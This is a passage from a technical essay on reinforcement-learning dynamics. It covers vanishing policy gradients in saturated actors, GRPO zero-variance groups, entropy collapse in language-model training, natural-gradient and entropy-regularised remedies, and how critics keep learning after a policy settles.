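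The square-root rule predicts that gradient quality will decline over training as a policy settles down, but the experiment is not a clean test of that rule. Ilyas and colleagues report that the agents were "nowhere near the maximum reward", so they had plenty left to learn. Each batch also contains fewer complete episodes as training proceeds, and Ilyas and colleagues note that this reduces the number of independent samples behind an estimate.

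The robots' actions are also continuous, which changes the mathematics. PPO usually draws such actions from a normal distribution with some mean μ and standard deviation s. Suppose that the expected return rises with slope k near the mean. The advantage of an action a is then k(a − μ), the derivative of its log-probability with respect to μ is (a − μ)/s², and the average of their product is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(a-\mu)}{s^2}\,k\,(a-\mu)\right] = k$$

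The expected gradient for the mean doesn't depend on s. A narrower policy has smaller advantages, but unlike in the softmax case, the derivative grows enough to compensate. The larger derivative also amplifies noise in the returns, so the signal-to-noise ratio still falls as the policy narrows.

### Groups of answers instead of a critic

Language-model training provides more direct measurements of a signal that runs out. Many developers now train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. A widely used algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. For each prompt the model writes a group of G answers, the checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and every token (a word or a piece of one) in answer i receives the same advantage:

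$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

From here on, p is the chance that an answer is correct. If all answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing about reward. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, gives the probability of such a zero-variance group as

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the probability that a group of eight samples all succeed or all fail, leaving every advantage relative to the group mean at zero, is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is 0.8% at p = 0.5, 66% at p = 0.95 and 92% at p = 0.99. The formula is symmetric, so a model that almost never solves a problem gets as little signal from it as one that almost always does.

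A policy with a high p isn't necessarily near-deterministic. A model may spread its probability over many ways of writing a correct solution, so its entropy is high even though its rewards are identical. Such a policy is undecided between equally good actions rather than saturated.

Koyluoglu also proves that in a mixed group, the absolute advantages add up to a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards. For G = 8, the sum is 7.5 if four answers are correct, which is the largest possible value, and 4.9 if seven are, which is 66% of that maximum. Without the division by the standard deviation, it would be 44%. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) shows that the length of the whole gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

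With small groups, the signal eventually falls faster than the square-root rate from the two-action example. When p is very close to 1, most groups have no wrong answer, so they contain no contrast for normalisation to amplify. Nearly all the other groups have exactly one wrong answer. Averaged over all groups of eight, the summed absolute advantages are about 1.8 at p = 0.95, 0.39 at 0.99 and 0.04 at 0.999. From 0.99 to 0.999, the signal falls by a factor of about ten, in proportion to 1 − p.

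Zero-variance groups are common. Koyluoglu had an untrained model, Qwen3-1.7B, answer each of 37,970 mathematics problems eight times, and for 51.4% of the problems the answers were all correct or all incorrect. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports on a GRPO run of 16,882 steps, with groups of eight, on MATH, a set of competition problems. The share of zero-variance groups rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late.

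The rise is what one would expect as a model masters its problems, but the figures of Yu and colleagues combine all-correct and all-wrong groups. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that in training runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, more than 35% of the problems yielded no correct answer. Much of the missing signal in such runs therefore comes from problems that are too hard, where the model may be far from certain of any answer. Filtering out or reselecting prompts can avoid some of the waste.

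### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures how settled the policy is more directly than the rewards do. A language model chooses one token at a time, so researchers usually average the entropy over the positions in its answers. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO. Its average entropy started at about 0.25 nats, dropped sharply in the first 50 steps and soon came close to zero, a pattern researchers call entropy collapse.

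Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, derive which updates cause it. They assume a separate logit for each token in each context. Up to a positive weight, a sampled token with probability π and advantage A then changes the entropy H at its position by

$$-A\,\pi(1-\pi)\,(\log \pi + H)$$

The last bracket is positive for a likely token and negative for an unlikely one. Rewarding a likely token or penalising an unlikely one therefore lowers entropy, while rewarding an unlikely token or penalising a likely one raises it. When Hao and colleagues trained only on correct answers, entropy collapsed rapidly, and when they trained only on wrong ones, it stayed high. The factor π(1 − π) also governs the actor's logit gradient, which helps explain why the decline in entropy levels off once most tokens are almost certain.

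Most tokens in correct answers are ones the model was already almost certain to write. GRPO gives these tokens, whose true advantage is close to zero, the same positive advantage as the decisive ones. *UloRL* (2025) tested the effect of excluding the near-certain tokens in correct answers from the update. In three models, entropy fell under ordinary training but rose with the exclusion. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages, and links severe collapse to poor calibration, a mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

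In the two-action example, the policy became certain because one action was better. These results show that a sampled update with a coarse advantage can also make a token more likely because it happened to appear in a sample that received a high reward.

Low entropy in turn limits further learning. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Shen that the length of the policy gradient is at most twice the policy's entropy. The gradient must therefore be near zero when entropy is, though it can also be near zero when entropy is not.

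Entropy is a poor guide to performance in language models too. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a method called GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training. The resulting 3- and 7-billion-parameter models still solved 61% and 71% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test. Methods that preserved more entropy did not consistently do better.

### Updates that do not come from reward

A policy can keep changing after reward has stopped guiding it. Many GRPO runs include a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model before training. The penalty has a gradient whether or not the rewards in a group differ. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated this effect by training a model on only 190 mathematics problems, each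 of which it had answered correctly in all or none of 512 attempts. The advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the update, so training mainly held the model near its starting point instead of improving it.

Even without a KL penalty, the optimizer can keep changing the parameters after the signal has almost vanished. Adam carries momentum from earlier gradients, and weight decay pulls all parameters slowly towards zero. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, name both as likely reasons why one of their models got worse at this stage. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model to imitate example solutions, for between 1.0 and 5.8 passes through the data, then applied GRPO without a KL penalty.

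| Passes of imitation training | Entropy before GRPO (nats) | Chance of a correct program before GRPO | Best chance of at least one success in ten tries during GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

More imitation training made the model slightly better and more certain at first, but much worse at learning from reward. In one run of the most heavily trained version, the chance of a correct program fell from 8.5% at step 50 to 2.0% at step 200. At 2.0%, about 85% of groups of eight programs contain no correct one. Aphale and Liu calculate that most groups are all wrong when this chance is below 8.3%. By symmetry, most groups are all correct when it is above 91.7%.

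A second model, which started with a success chance of at least 35%, showed no such decline. That fits the account, although the two models differ in many other ways. Aphale and Liu did not isolate the effects of momentum and weight decay, so their role is inferred. The collapse was towards failure, so it is an example of a policy saturating on the wrong behaviour rather than mastering its task.

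*Not All Entropy Is Equal* reports a more abrupt case. One 7-billion-parameter model fell from 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000, and stayed near zero. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, so almost none contained a final result. Most updates in that period had no differences in reward to learn from, and the model had no way to recover.

Training on other prompts can restore the signal in a state where the actor has stopped learning from its own samples, because all prompts share the same parameters. Koyluoglu cites a study of search agents in which about 20% of the distinct queries went from identical to differing rewards during training.

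### Language-model training with a critic

GRPO has no learned critic, so its zero-variance groups show only the actor's half of the asymmetry. A group whose answers are all correct might still have corrected a critic that predicted a success rate of 70%. Evidence for the critic's half has to come from the smaller number of projects that train language models with PPO.

These critics do continue to improve while the actor trains. The usual measure is explained variance, which compares the variance of the prediction error with that of the returns:

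$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(G - V)}{\text{Var}(G)}$$

Here G is the return, not the group size. A perfect critic scores 1, a constant prediction scores 0, and a critic that adds noise scores below 0. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) measured this score on held-out data every 50 steps while training models to use search tools. The score passed 0.60 after about 100 steps for the larger model and 150 for the smaller one, and ended at 0.79 and 0.76 respectively.

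*T1* (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter agent to work in a computer terminal, with a critic of the same size. When the critic was trained for a round before the actor's first update, its explained variance settled between 0.71 and 0.86. In an earlier run without this warm-up and with a different reward, explained variance began at −33.6 and was negative for 30 of the 58 recorded steps. The agent in the warmed-up run was far from saturated, averaging a reward of about 0.35. Both studies average over whole trajectories, so we can't tell from their figures whether the critic kept learning in the states where the policy had settled.

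A critic can also have high explained variance and still miss changes in value within an answer. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examines a critic that predicts, at each token, whether the finished answer will be correct. The paper estimates the true value at intermediate points by having the model complete the answer many times from each one. These values often jumped from one reasoning step to the next, but the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat. During training, the critic became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and worse at tracking changes in value within an answer.

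Part of the reason lies in the targets. With no discounting and a reward only at the end, every position in an answer has the same target R, the final reward. For an answer with T tokens and predictions v₁ to v_T with mean v̄, the average squared error L splits into two parts:

$$L = (\bar{v} - R)^2 + \text{Var}(v_1,\dots,v_T)$$

The last term penalises any variation in the critic's predictions within the answer. A perfect critic's predictions would still vary, because the same partial answer can lead to different rewards, but the penalty makes it harder to learn from one completion at a time. When Li, Yan and colleagues trained the critic on only a few well-separated positions per answer, its squared error fell by 36% at 30% of the way through the answer, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%. As in the robot experiments, the ordinary critic had fitted its targets but missed much of the true value function.

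*TPPO* (2026) holds the actor fixed so that the values the critic must learn do not change. A critic that predicts value by summing a contribution from each position correctly predicted the direction of local value changes about 2 to 3 percentage points more often than a standard critic. How well a critic uses the available signal therefore depends on its design as well as on the policy.

Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) studied both halves together most closely in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*. They trained language models with two small critics, each of which learned from different answers to the same prompts, and recorded where the critics disagreed. States where the critics agreed most also had low policy entropy. When each batch was reused four times, setting the actor's advantages to zero in the 20% of states where the critics agreed most raised accuracy by about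 6 points. The advantages in those states apparently added more noise than signal, as the two-action example would predict for nearly certain choices.

The reverse did not hold, since the critics sometimes disagreed strongly in states where the policy had low entropy. At least one critic must have been wrong in those states. The asymmetry predicts this pattern, but disagreement is only an indirect measure of error. Two critics that start from the same pretrained model can share a mistake, and a single snapshot of their disagreement doesn't show whether either would later correct its errors.

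## Update rules under which the signal does not fade

The vanishing gradient is specific to softmax actors that follow the plain gradient of expected return. Other update rules, several of them in common use, keep a near-deterministic actor learning. Each has its own requirement, usually accurate value estimates for actions the agent rarely or never takes.

### Actions on a continuous scale

For a Gaussian actor, which draws its actions from a normal distribution with mean μ and spread s, the expected gradient for the mean stays equal to the slope k of the return as s shrinks. That result assumed a constant slope, but for a curved Q it still holds in the limit. Write the action as μ + sw, where w is a standard normal random number. In a single state, the gradient for the mean is then

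$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{Q(\mu+sw)\,w}{s}\right] \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{Q(\mu)\,w}{s} + Q'(\mu)\,w^2\right] = Q'(\mu)$$

because w averages to 0 and w² to 1. Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, give a short proof along these lines. The result itself goes back to Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, who proved it for a wide class of policies. With many states and a neural network, the limit is proportional to

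$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta \left.\frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}\right|_{a=\mu_\theta}\right]$$

where the average runs over the states that the agent visits. This is the deterministic policy gradient. It vanishes where Q is level at the current action, which can be a peak, a merely local peak or a plateau, but certainty alone doesn't make it vanish.

A Gaussian actor can improve by shifting its favoured action slightly. A saturated softmax actor can improve only by moving probability to a different action, because it chooses among a few distinct moves, such as up and down in the five-cell world.

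The noise is another matter. With exact advantages, each visit contributes kw², which has mean k and variance 2k². Returns with additional noise of standard deviation σ raise the variance to 2k² + σ²/s². For k = 1, the number of visits needed before the signal equals the noise is:

| Spread s | Exact advantages | Noise with σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 102 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 10,002 |

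*Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (Han and Yang, 2026) calculates the estimator's exact variance for linear systems with quadratic costs. The estimator has no critic and weights each update by the whole return. In the one-step case, only one term of the variance grows like 1/s², and it comes from the part of the return that depends on the starting state and not on the action. A perfect critic would subtract exactly that part. Without a critic, a nearly deterministic policy is hard to maintain, because if the noise variance grows at least as fast as 1/s², a single update has a positive probability of moving the spread outside any fixed neighbourhood of zero. In the paper's numerical examples, exact gradients could make the policy nearly deterministic, but sampled gradients often failed to converge. *Policy Search by Target Distribution Learning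 for Continuous Control* (2019) reports similar instability on a task whose best action is always zero. Setting a lower limit on the variance reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

One signal in Han and Yang's formulas does fade. In their systems, the gradient for the logarithm of the spread is proportional to s², so it gives little indication of whether a narrow policy should widen again, even though the mean still receives the full slope.

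Silver and colleagues avoid the noise by making the actor deterministic. A separate, noisy behaviour policy collects the data, a critic learns Q from it, and the actor adjusts its actions along the gradient of Q with respect to the action. On a single-state problem with 50 action dimensions, this method outperformed a stochastic actor-critic by several orders of magnitude.

### Following the slope of a learned critic

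Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) applies the idea with neural networks. It stores past experience, trains a critic to predict Q from a state and an action, and moves the actor's output in the direction that raises the predicted value. Soft actor-critic (SAC) uses a stochastic actor and adds an entropy bonus, but it also updates the actor with gradients through the critic. Both actors can therefore move towards an action the agent has never tried, provided that the critic predicts a higher value there.

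Errors in the critic's slope then become errors in the actor's updates. Suppose a critic predicts the true Q plus 0.01 × sin(200a). Its predictions are never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope is wrong by up to 2. Na and Lee point out that critics are usually trained to predict values accurately, without directly constraining their slopes. When they trained DDPG on a problem with one state and a reward of 1 for actions in a narrow interval around 0.5, the learned critic varied irregularly across the whole range of actions, and its slopes were noisy. One of the conditions Silver and colleagues give for a learned critic to yield the correct gradient is that it minimises the error in the slope itself. They concede that their own algorithms don't exactly meet this condition, because unbiased samples of the true slope are hard to get.

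Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The Problem with DDPG*, show that such errors alone can saturate an actor. Their environment is a line on which the agent may move up to 0.1 in either direction per step. Any step to the left from the start earns the reward and ends the episode. When they removed the reward, the actor still saturated within a short time, at 0.1 or −0.1 in every state, because the randomly initialised critic was not perfectly flat and the actor followed its gradient.

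With the reward restored and a random action on 10% of steps, about 1% of 10,000 runs failed even after 100,000 training steps. In every failed run, the actor had converged on moving right. Random steps to the left kept producing rewards, so a lack of exploration did not cause the failures. The critic had learned that a step to the left from the start is worth 1. It had also learned, correctly for this actor, that small changes to a step to the right do not affect its value. The critic's slope at the actor's action was therefore zero, so the actor stopped changing. The critic stopped changing too, because its predictions already matched their targets.

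Matheron and colleagues then replaced the behaviour policy with the optimal one after 20,000 steps, so that the agent collected ideal data, but the stuck runs did not recover. How early a run found the reward mattered more. Every run that found it within 50 steps succeeded, compared with 87% of those that had not found it in the first 1,600. The actor drifted to the right about half the time, but fewer runs than that failed, because a neural network usually smooths the step in Q into a slope that the actor can climb.

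The actor stalls here for a different reason than in softmax saturation. The critic has learned the value of the better action, but the actor's update cannot use it. An update that also evaluates actions further from the current one can. When Matheron and colleagues had the critic score 100 random actions and trained the actor towards the best, the success rate quickly reached 100%. SAC, whose actor samples a range of actions, did equally well.

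### The natural gradient

The best-known remedy for softmax actors is the natural policy gradient, which finds the direction that raises the return most for a given change in the policy's probabilities, rather than for a given change in the parameters as the plain gradient does. It multiplies the plain gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the action probabilities are to each parameter. Near saturation, a large change in the logits barely alters the probabilities, so the natural gradient takes correspondingly larger steps.

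With a separate logit for every action in every state, the factor π(a) cancels. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) writes the resulting update as

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\; e^{\eta A(s,a)}$$

Each logit thus moves by the advantage itself. As *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) notes, this is the multiplicative weights rule, long familiar from online learning. With two actions, the advantages are (1 − p)D and −pD, and their difference is D at every value of p. The logit difference therefore grows by ηD per update for as long as training lasts. For D = 1 and a learning rate of 1, starting from even odds:

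| Probability of the better action | Time with the plain gradient | Time with the natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 54 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 506 | 6.9 |
| 0.9999 | about 5,000 | 9.2 |

Each additional 9 in the probability of the correct action now takes a constant 2.3 units of time, and an actor that puts probability 0.999 on the wrong action returns to even odds in 6.9 units. The shortfall shrinks exponentially rather than as 1/t. *On the Linear convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Algorithm* (2021) extends this result to many states by proving that late in training the advantages of suboptimal actions stay below a fixed negative number.

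The policy also no longer stalls on the second-best action when the rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Each update multiplies the odds of the best action against the second-best by the same factor, e^(0.1η), where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.4, the best action overtakes the second-best after about 40 updates, whereas the plain gradient needed more than 7,000 to leave the second-best action.

The natural gradient update also doesn't depend on how often the policy visits a state. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) observes that the exact update doesn't depend on where episodes start, provided that every state has some chance of being the starting state. In the rare conflict state where the plain gradient was about a millionth of D, the natural gradient would move the logit difference by the full D.

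All this assumes that the algorithm knows the advantage of every action. An agent that estimates advantages from its own choices, dividing each observation by the action's probability to correct for rarity, gets a signal-to-noise ratio of about √(1 − p) per visit, as with the plain gradient. A critic that predicts Q, unlike one that predicts only V, can supply estimates for rarely chosen actions, but the actor then relies on extrapolation. Alfano and Rebeschini (2022), in *Linear Convergence for Natural Policy Gradient with Log-linear Policy Parametrization*, prove fast convergence for actors built on fixed features, up to an error term that grows with the errors in the estimated Q.

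The natural gradient also fails to preserve the signal for some policies. For the mean of a Gaussian policy, the Fisher information is 1/s², so multiplying by its inverse turns the constant slope k into s²k, which vanishes as the policy narrows. Silver and colleagues avoid this by using a metric for deterministic policies that does not depend on the spread.

### Paying the actor to stay undecided

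Entropy regularisation changes the objective instead of the geometry, with a temperature τ that sets the strength of the entropy bonus. As Mei and colleagues show, the logit gradient keeps its familiar form, with the advantage replaced by a soft advantage. In a problem with one state, this is

$$\tilde{A}(a) = A(a) - \tau\,\big(\log \pi(a) + H\big)$$

The entropy bonus subtracts τ log π(a) from the reward of each action a. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so the bonus favours rare actions over common ones. The reward and the bonus balance when the policy equals softmax(r/τ), where r is the vector of rewards. With two actions, let p be the probability of the better one and D the difference in reward. The logit difference x then changes at the rate 2p(1 − p)(D − τx) and converges to D/τ, but without the bonus it would grow without limit.

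Mei and colleagues prove that the policy approaches this balance exponentially fast. The factor p(1 − p) is still there, however, and the exponential rate depends on the probability of the rarest action. For D = 1, linearising the equation around the balance point gives the time in which the remaining error in the logit difference halves:

| Temperature τ | Final probability of the better action | Shortfall in reward | Halving time |
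|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 260 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 76,000 |

Keeping the signal usable therefore requires a policy that takes the worse action some of the time. A weak bonus avoids most of the resulting loss, but convergence, though still exponential, is then very slow.

An entropy bonus also helps more by keeping the actor out of saturation than by pulling it out. At τ = 0.2 and a probability of 0.001 on the better action, the bonus raises the gradient from 0.001 to 0.0024, which is still tiny. But an actor trained with this bonus stops at a probability of 0.993 on the better action. If the two rewards then swap, even the plain gradient would return the actor to even odds in about 79 time units, compared with 5,000 from 0.9999.

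Mei and colleagues consider two ways of removing the bias. The first is to train with the bonus until the best action is the most probable, then switch it off. This restores the 1/t rate and avoids the long delays caused by a bad start, but the length of the first phase depends on the action gap, which the designer doesn't know. The second is to lower τ gradually. They have only partial results for this method, because the probability of the least likely action then goes to zero and their proof no longer holds.

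### Entropy control in language models

A fixed entropy bonus can cause problems in language-model training. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists instability and limits on reward improvement among the drawbacks of classical entropy and KL regularisation. Many recent methods instead monitor the entropy and correct it when it leaves the desired range.

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, subtract β(log π + H) from each token's advantage. The result is the soft advantage under a different name. A controller doubles the strength of the correction whenever entropy is below its starting level and halves it when entropy is above. Their second method adjusts PPO's clipping range. A higher upper limit lets unlikely tokens in successful answers gain more probability per round. Both methods outscored the algorithms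 they were built on, GRPO and its variant DAPO, on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that require using software tools.

In their most relevant experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on one of these domains and then on the other. Models trained with GRPO, which had removed nearly 90% of their entropy, did poorly in the second domain, while models that kept their entropy continued to learn. This fits the idea that a saturated actor has trouble responding to new rewards, although the methods differ in more than their final entropy.

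Rounding errors caused some of the entropy collapse. Common training software stores log-probabilities in a 16-bit format with few significant digits, which biases the ratio between new and old probabilities upwards. Tokens with positive advantages therefore reach the upper clipping limit too early, and rare good tokens gain less than they should. After Petrenko and colleagues fixed the rounding and switched to a more precise 16-bit format, entropy under DAPO rose in a setting where it had collapsed. With the more precise format, a simple algorithm that used each batch for only one update got their best AppWorld scores, 79% on the normal test tasks and 71% on the harder ones, with no explicit entropy control.

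*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* compares many ways of controlling entropy on one 7-billion-parameter model, with these averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Final entropy (nats) | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
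| Entropy bonus that switches on below a threshold | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Limited updates where advantage and log-probability rise together | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| Positive advantages reweighted to hold entropy near 0.2 | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |

Entropy varies thirtyfold while accuracy stays within two points. The gain is in the last column, where more varied answers solve a few more problems. Other papers report larger improvements. *STARE* (2026) reweights tokens by how surprising they are and steers entropy towards a target. It beat DAPO and other methods by 4% to 8% on two years of a mathematics competition, and kept training stable for thousands of steps. Xu and colleagues' method, which balances the updates that raise entropy against those that lower it, performed best across two base models and six benchmarks.

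Runs can also fail with entropy rising. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring, and a later version whose entropy exploded. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) examines runs in which entropy rose sharply as reward collapsed. Suppressing the tokens that were about to raise entropy the most made training more stable, while suppressing those about to lower it made reward collapse sooner. Entropy control keeps alternatives in the sample, but the reward still has to distinguish between them.

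### Limiting what one reward can teach

Entropy methods hold a policy back with a counterforce. Action-conditioned TD error (ACTDE), a proposal from 2023, instead limits how much a reward can move the policy in total. In the one-step advantage estimate, it replaces the value of the state with the predicted value of the action that the agent took:

$$A^*(s,a) = r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)$$

In the designers' example, a language model completes "We had a" with "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for 0.5. Each update adds the estimated advantage to the chosen word's logit. Suppose the critic starts at 0 and always adopts the latest reward as its prediction. After a "party" it predicts 0.5, so the next "wedding" adds 0.5 to that word's logit. The critic then predicts 1, so the next "party" subtracts 0.5 from its own logit. The cycle repeats, and the logit difference grows without limit.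 Under ACTDE, the first "wedding" adds 1 to its logit and sets its predicted value to 1, so later ones add nothing. "Party" gains 0.5 in the same way. If the two words start out equally likely, they end with probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38. This policy is softmax(r), which an entropy bonus with τ = 1 would also give.

Under ACTDE, the actor stops updating when the prediction for an action is correct, whatever that action's probability, so in this example the actor's and critic's errors reach zero together. But the final policy depends on the scale of the rewards, and multiplying both rewards by ten would move it to 99.3% "wedding". The agent also still has to take a rare action before it can learn anything about it.

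The results were mixed when the designers trained a small transformer to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against its own previous move. PPO immediately learned to alternate between cooperating and defecting. ACTDE didn't settle on any pure strategy, but its ten runs gave different results and converged very slowly, if at all. After seeing results with different payoffs, the designers leaned towards thinking that ACTDE was drifting to a uniform policy, which would mean it was losing information about reward instead of storing a fixed amount. Details such as advantage normalisation also changed the outcome.

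One commenter argued that the critic's constant learning rate causes the oscillation, not the definition of the advantage, and that collapse is more likely due to insufficient exploration. The softmax calculations partly support this, because an actor with exact advantages and no oscillation still approaches certainty. The designers replied that ACTDE converges even with a constant learning rate. Another objection was that an agent that knows which option is best should nearly always take it, whereas a softmax over rewards will always choose the worse option some of the time. The designers answered that they see reward as a tool for shaping how a system makes decisions, and that a line of reasoning doesn't need unlimited reinforcement to be learned. A commenter also asked whether the method amounts to predicting rewards and sampling in proportion to their exponentials. One of the designers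 agreed that it does when each action has a separate entry and the starting policy is uniform, but pointed out that a language model starts from a pretrained policy, which ACTDE would adjust by a limited amount.

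## What the critic goes on learning after the policy has settled

When the critic is trained on full returns, its prediction error is also the actor's estimated advantage, but only the actor's update shrinks as the policy becomes more certain. Suppose the prediction is 0.5 too low and the policy chooses between two actions, taking one with probability 0.99. At a learning rate of 1, one update after the more likely action changes the logit by about 0.005 and the prediction by 0.5.

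Whether the critic has anything left to learn by then depends on how quickly its errors disappear.

### How long errors last

Learning the values of a fixed policy is known as policy evaluation. *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2023) develops a theory of its learning curves for critics built on fixed features. The simplest case is a critic that stores one value per state, learns from full returns and minimises half the squared error. Under gradient flow, its error e in a state with visitation share d(s) follows

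$$\frac{de}{dt} = -d(s)\,e, \qquad e(t) = e(0)\,e^{-d(s)\,t}$$

With a fixed target, the critic's error decays exponentially, whereas the actor's logit gradient falls only as 1/(2t). In a problem with a single state and an action gap of 1, the actor needs 54 time units to reach a probability of 0.99. By then, the critic's error is about 10⁻²⁴ of its initial value.

The critic's target still moves slightly because the policy is still improving. The policy's value is about 1/(2t) below the maximum, so it rises at a rate of 1/(2t²), and the critic lags behind by roughly that amount. At t = 54 the lag is 0.00017, compared with a logit gradient of 0.0099. So in this idealised case the critic finishes learning first, and the actor keeps learning very slowly. The critic would keep learning after the actor has stopped only if its errors decayed slowly for some other reason.

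One such reason is that critics usually learn from targets that contain their own predictions. For example, a task might have no episodes and a policy that visits all states equally often. If every prediction is too high by e, the one-step target r + γV(s′) is too high by γe, so the measured error is only (1 − γ)e. If the errors instead alternate in sign from one step to the next, the measured error is (1 + γ)e. The table gives the resulting decay rates for γ = 0.999, leaving out the visitation share. The middle column uses λ = 0.95, a common choice in PPO.

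| Error in the predictions | One-step targets | λ = 0.95 | Full returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same in every state | 0.001 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Alternating from step to step | 2.0 | 1.03 | 1 |

With one-step targets, the critic corrects errors in the relative values of neighbouring states about 2,000 times faster than an error they all share. The gap is smaller when episodes end, because the value after the last step is zero and the critic can correct earlier predictions from there.

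This agrees with a more general result from Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022). *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* shows that temporal-difference learning tends to fit the non-smooth parts of the value function early, which discourages generalisation between states. On tasks with frequent rewards, networks trained this way generalised less than networks trained with policy gradients, and less than even randomly initialised ones. Later training may not correct this. In *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), networks that had first learned rapidly oscillating functions interpolated badly when they were then trained on the value function.

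In practice, critics retain large errors. Those that Ilyas and colleagues trained on simulated robots missed the true values by about 50%. Random returns keep the value loss above zero even for a perfect critic, so a high loss late in training doesn't prove that the critic is still learning. Comparing critics gives better evidence. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) trained agents on all 16 Procgen games for 25 million steps, with either a shared critic or one of two versions of a critic that had an additional conditioning input. Late in training, both conditioned versions had a lower average loss than the shared critic in 11 games. Some of the shared critic's remaining loss was therefore probably avoidable, though the averages don't show whether it came from states in which the policy had settled.

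### Accurate about the policy

The critic's targets also differ between states that call for the same action. If the agent in the five-cell world always moves down and γ = 0.9, the values of cells 1 to 3 are 0.81, 0.90 and 1. The correct action is the same in all three, so the actor can be perfect without distinguishing the cells, but the critic has to distinguish them because its targets depend on the distance to the reward. This is the main reason to expect that a critic might refine its representation of the rewarded goal after the actor has settled.

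The critic predicts the return of the current policy, not the value of reaching a goal. If the agent always moves up, the correct value is zero in every cell, including the one next to the reward. Further training makes the critic more accurate about a policy that never reaches the reward.

Likewise, suppose an agent in the cheese maze always goes to the upper right corner. If the cheese is off the agent's path, the correct value prediction is zero, even when the cheese is one step away. A critic could learn to make this prediction without learning to value cheese.

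### A settled policy visits fewer states

The critic's gradient still depends on the policy through the visitation share d(s). As the policy settles, some states almost disappear from the data.

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) show in *Bad Habits* how this can turn a harmless feature into a proxy. In one of their environments, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and must reach the goal of that colour at the other end. An agent that wanders has to remember the signal, but one that always takes an upper path after green and a lower path after purple can forget it, because its location reveals which signal it saw. They call this policy confounding and prove that a representation sufficient for predicting rewards and transitions under one policy may need fewer variables than one that works for all policies.

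They then tested trained agents in a maze where a patch of ice pushed them from one path to the other. PPO's return in this test maze rose with training, then fell once the agent had committed to its paths. DQN, an algorithm that learns action values from stored experience, kept performing well with a buffer of 100,000 steps, which still held data from earlier policies. It also declined when the buffer held only 10,000 steps. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the decline in this maze, but such noise was not enough in a second environment, Key2Door.

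In Key2Door, the agent has to fetch a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, calculates action values for a version in which the agent can observe whether it holds the key. They make it possible to work out how much a critic gains by using that information. Consider a critic that knows only the agent's location and predicts the average value there. In the last cell before the door, ignoring the key adds the following to its mean squared error:

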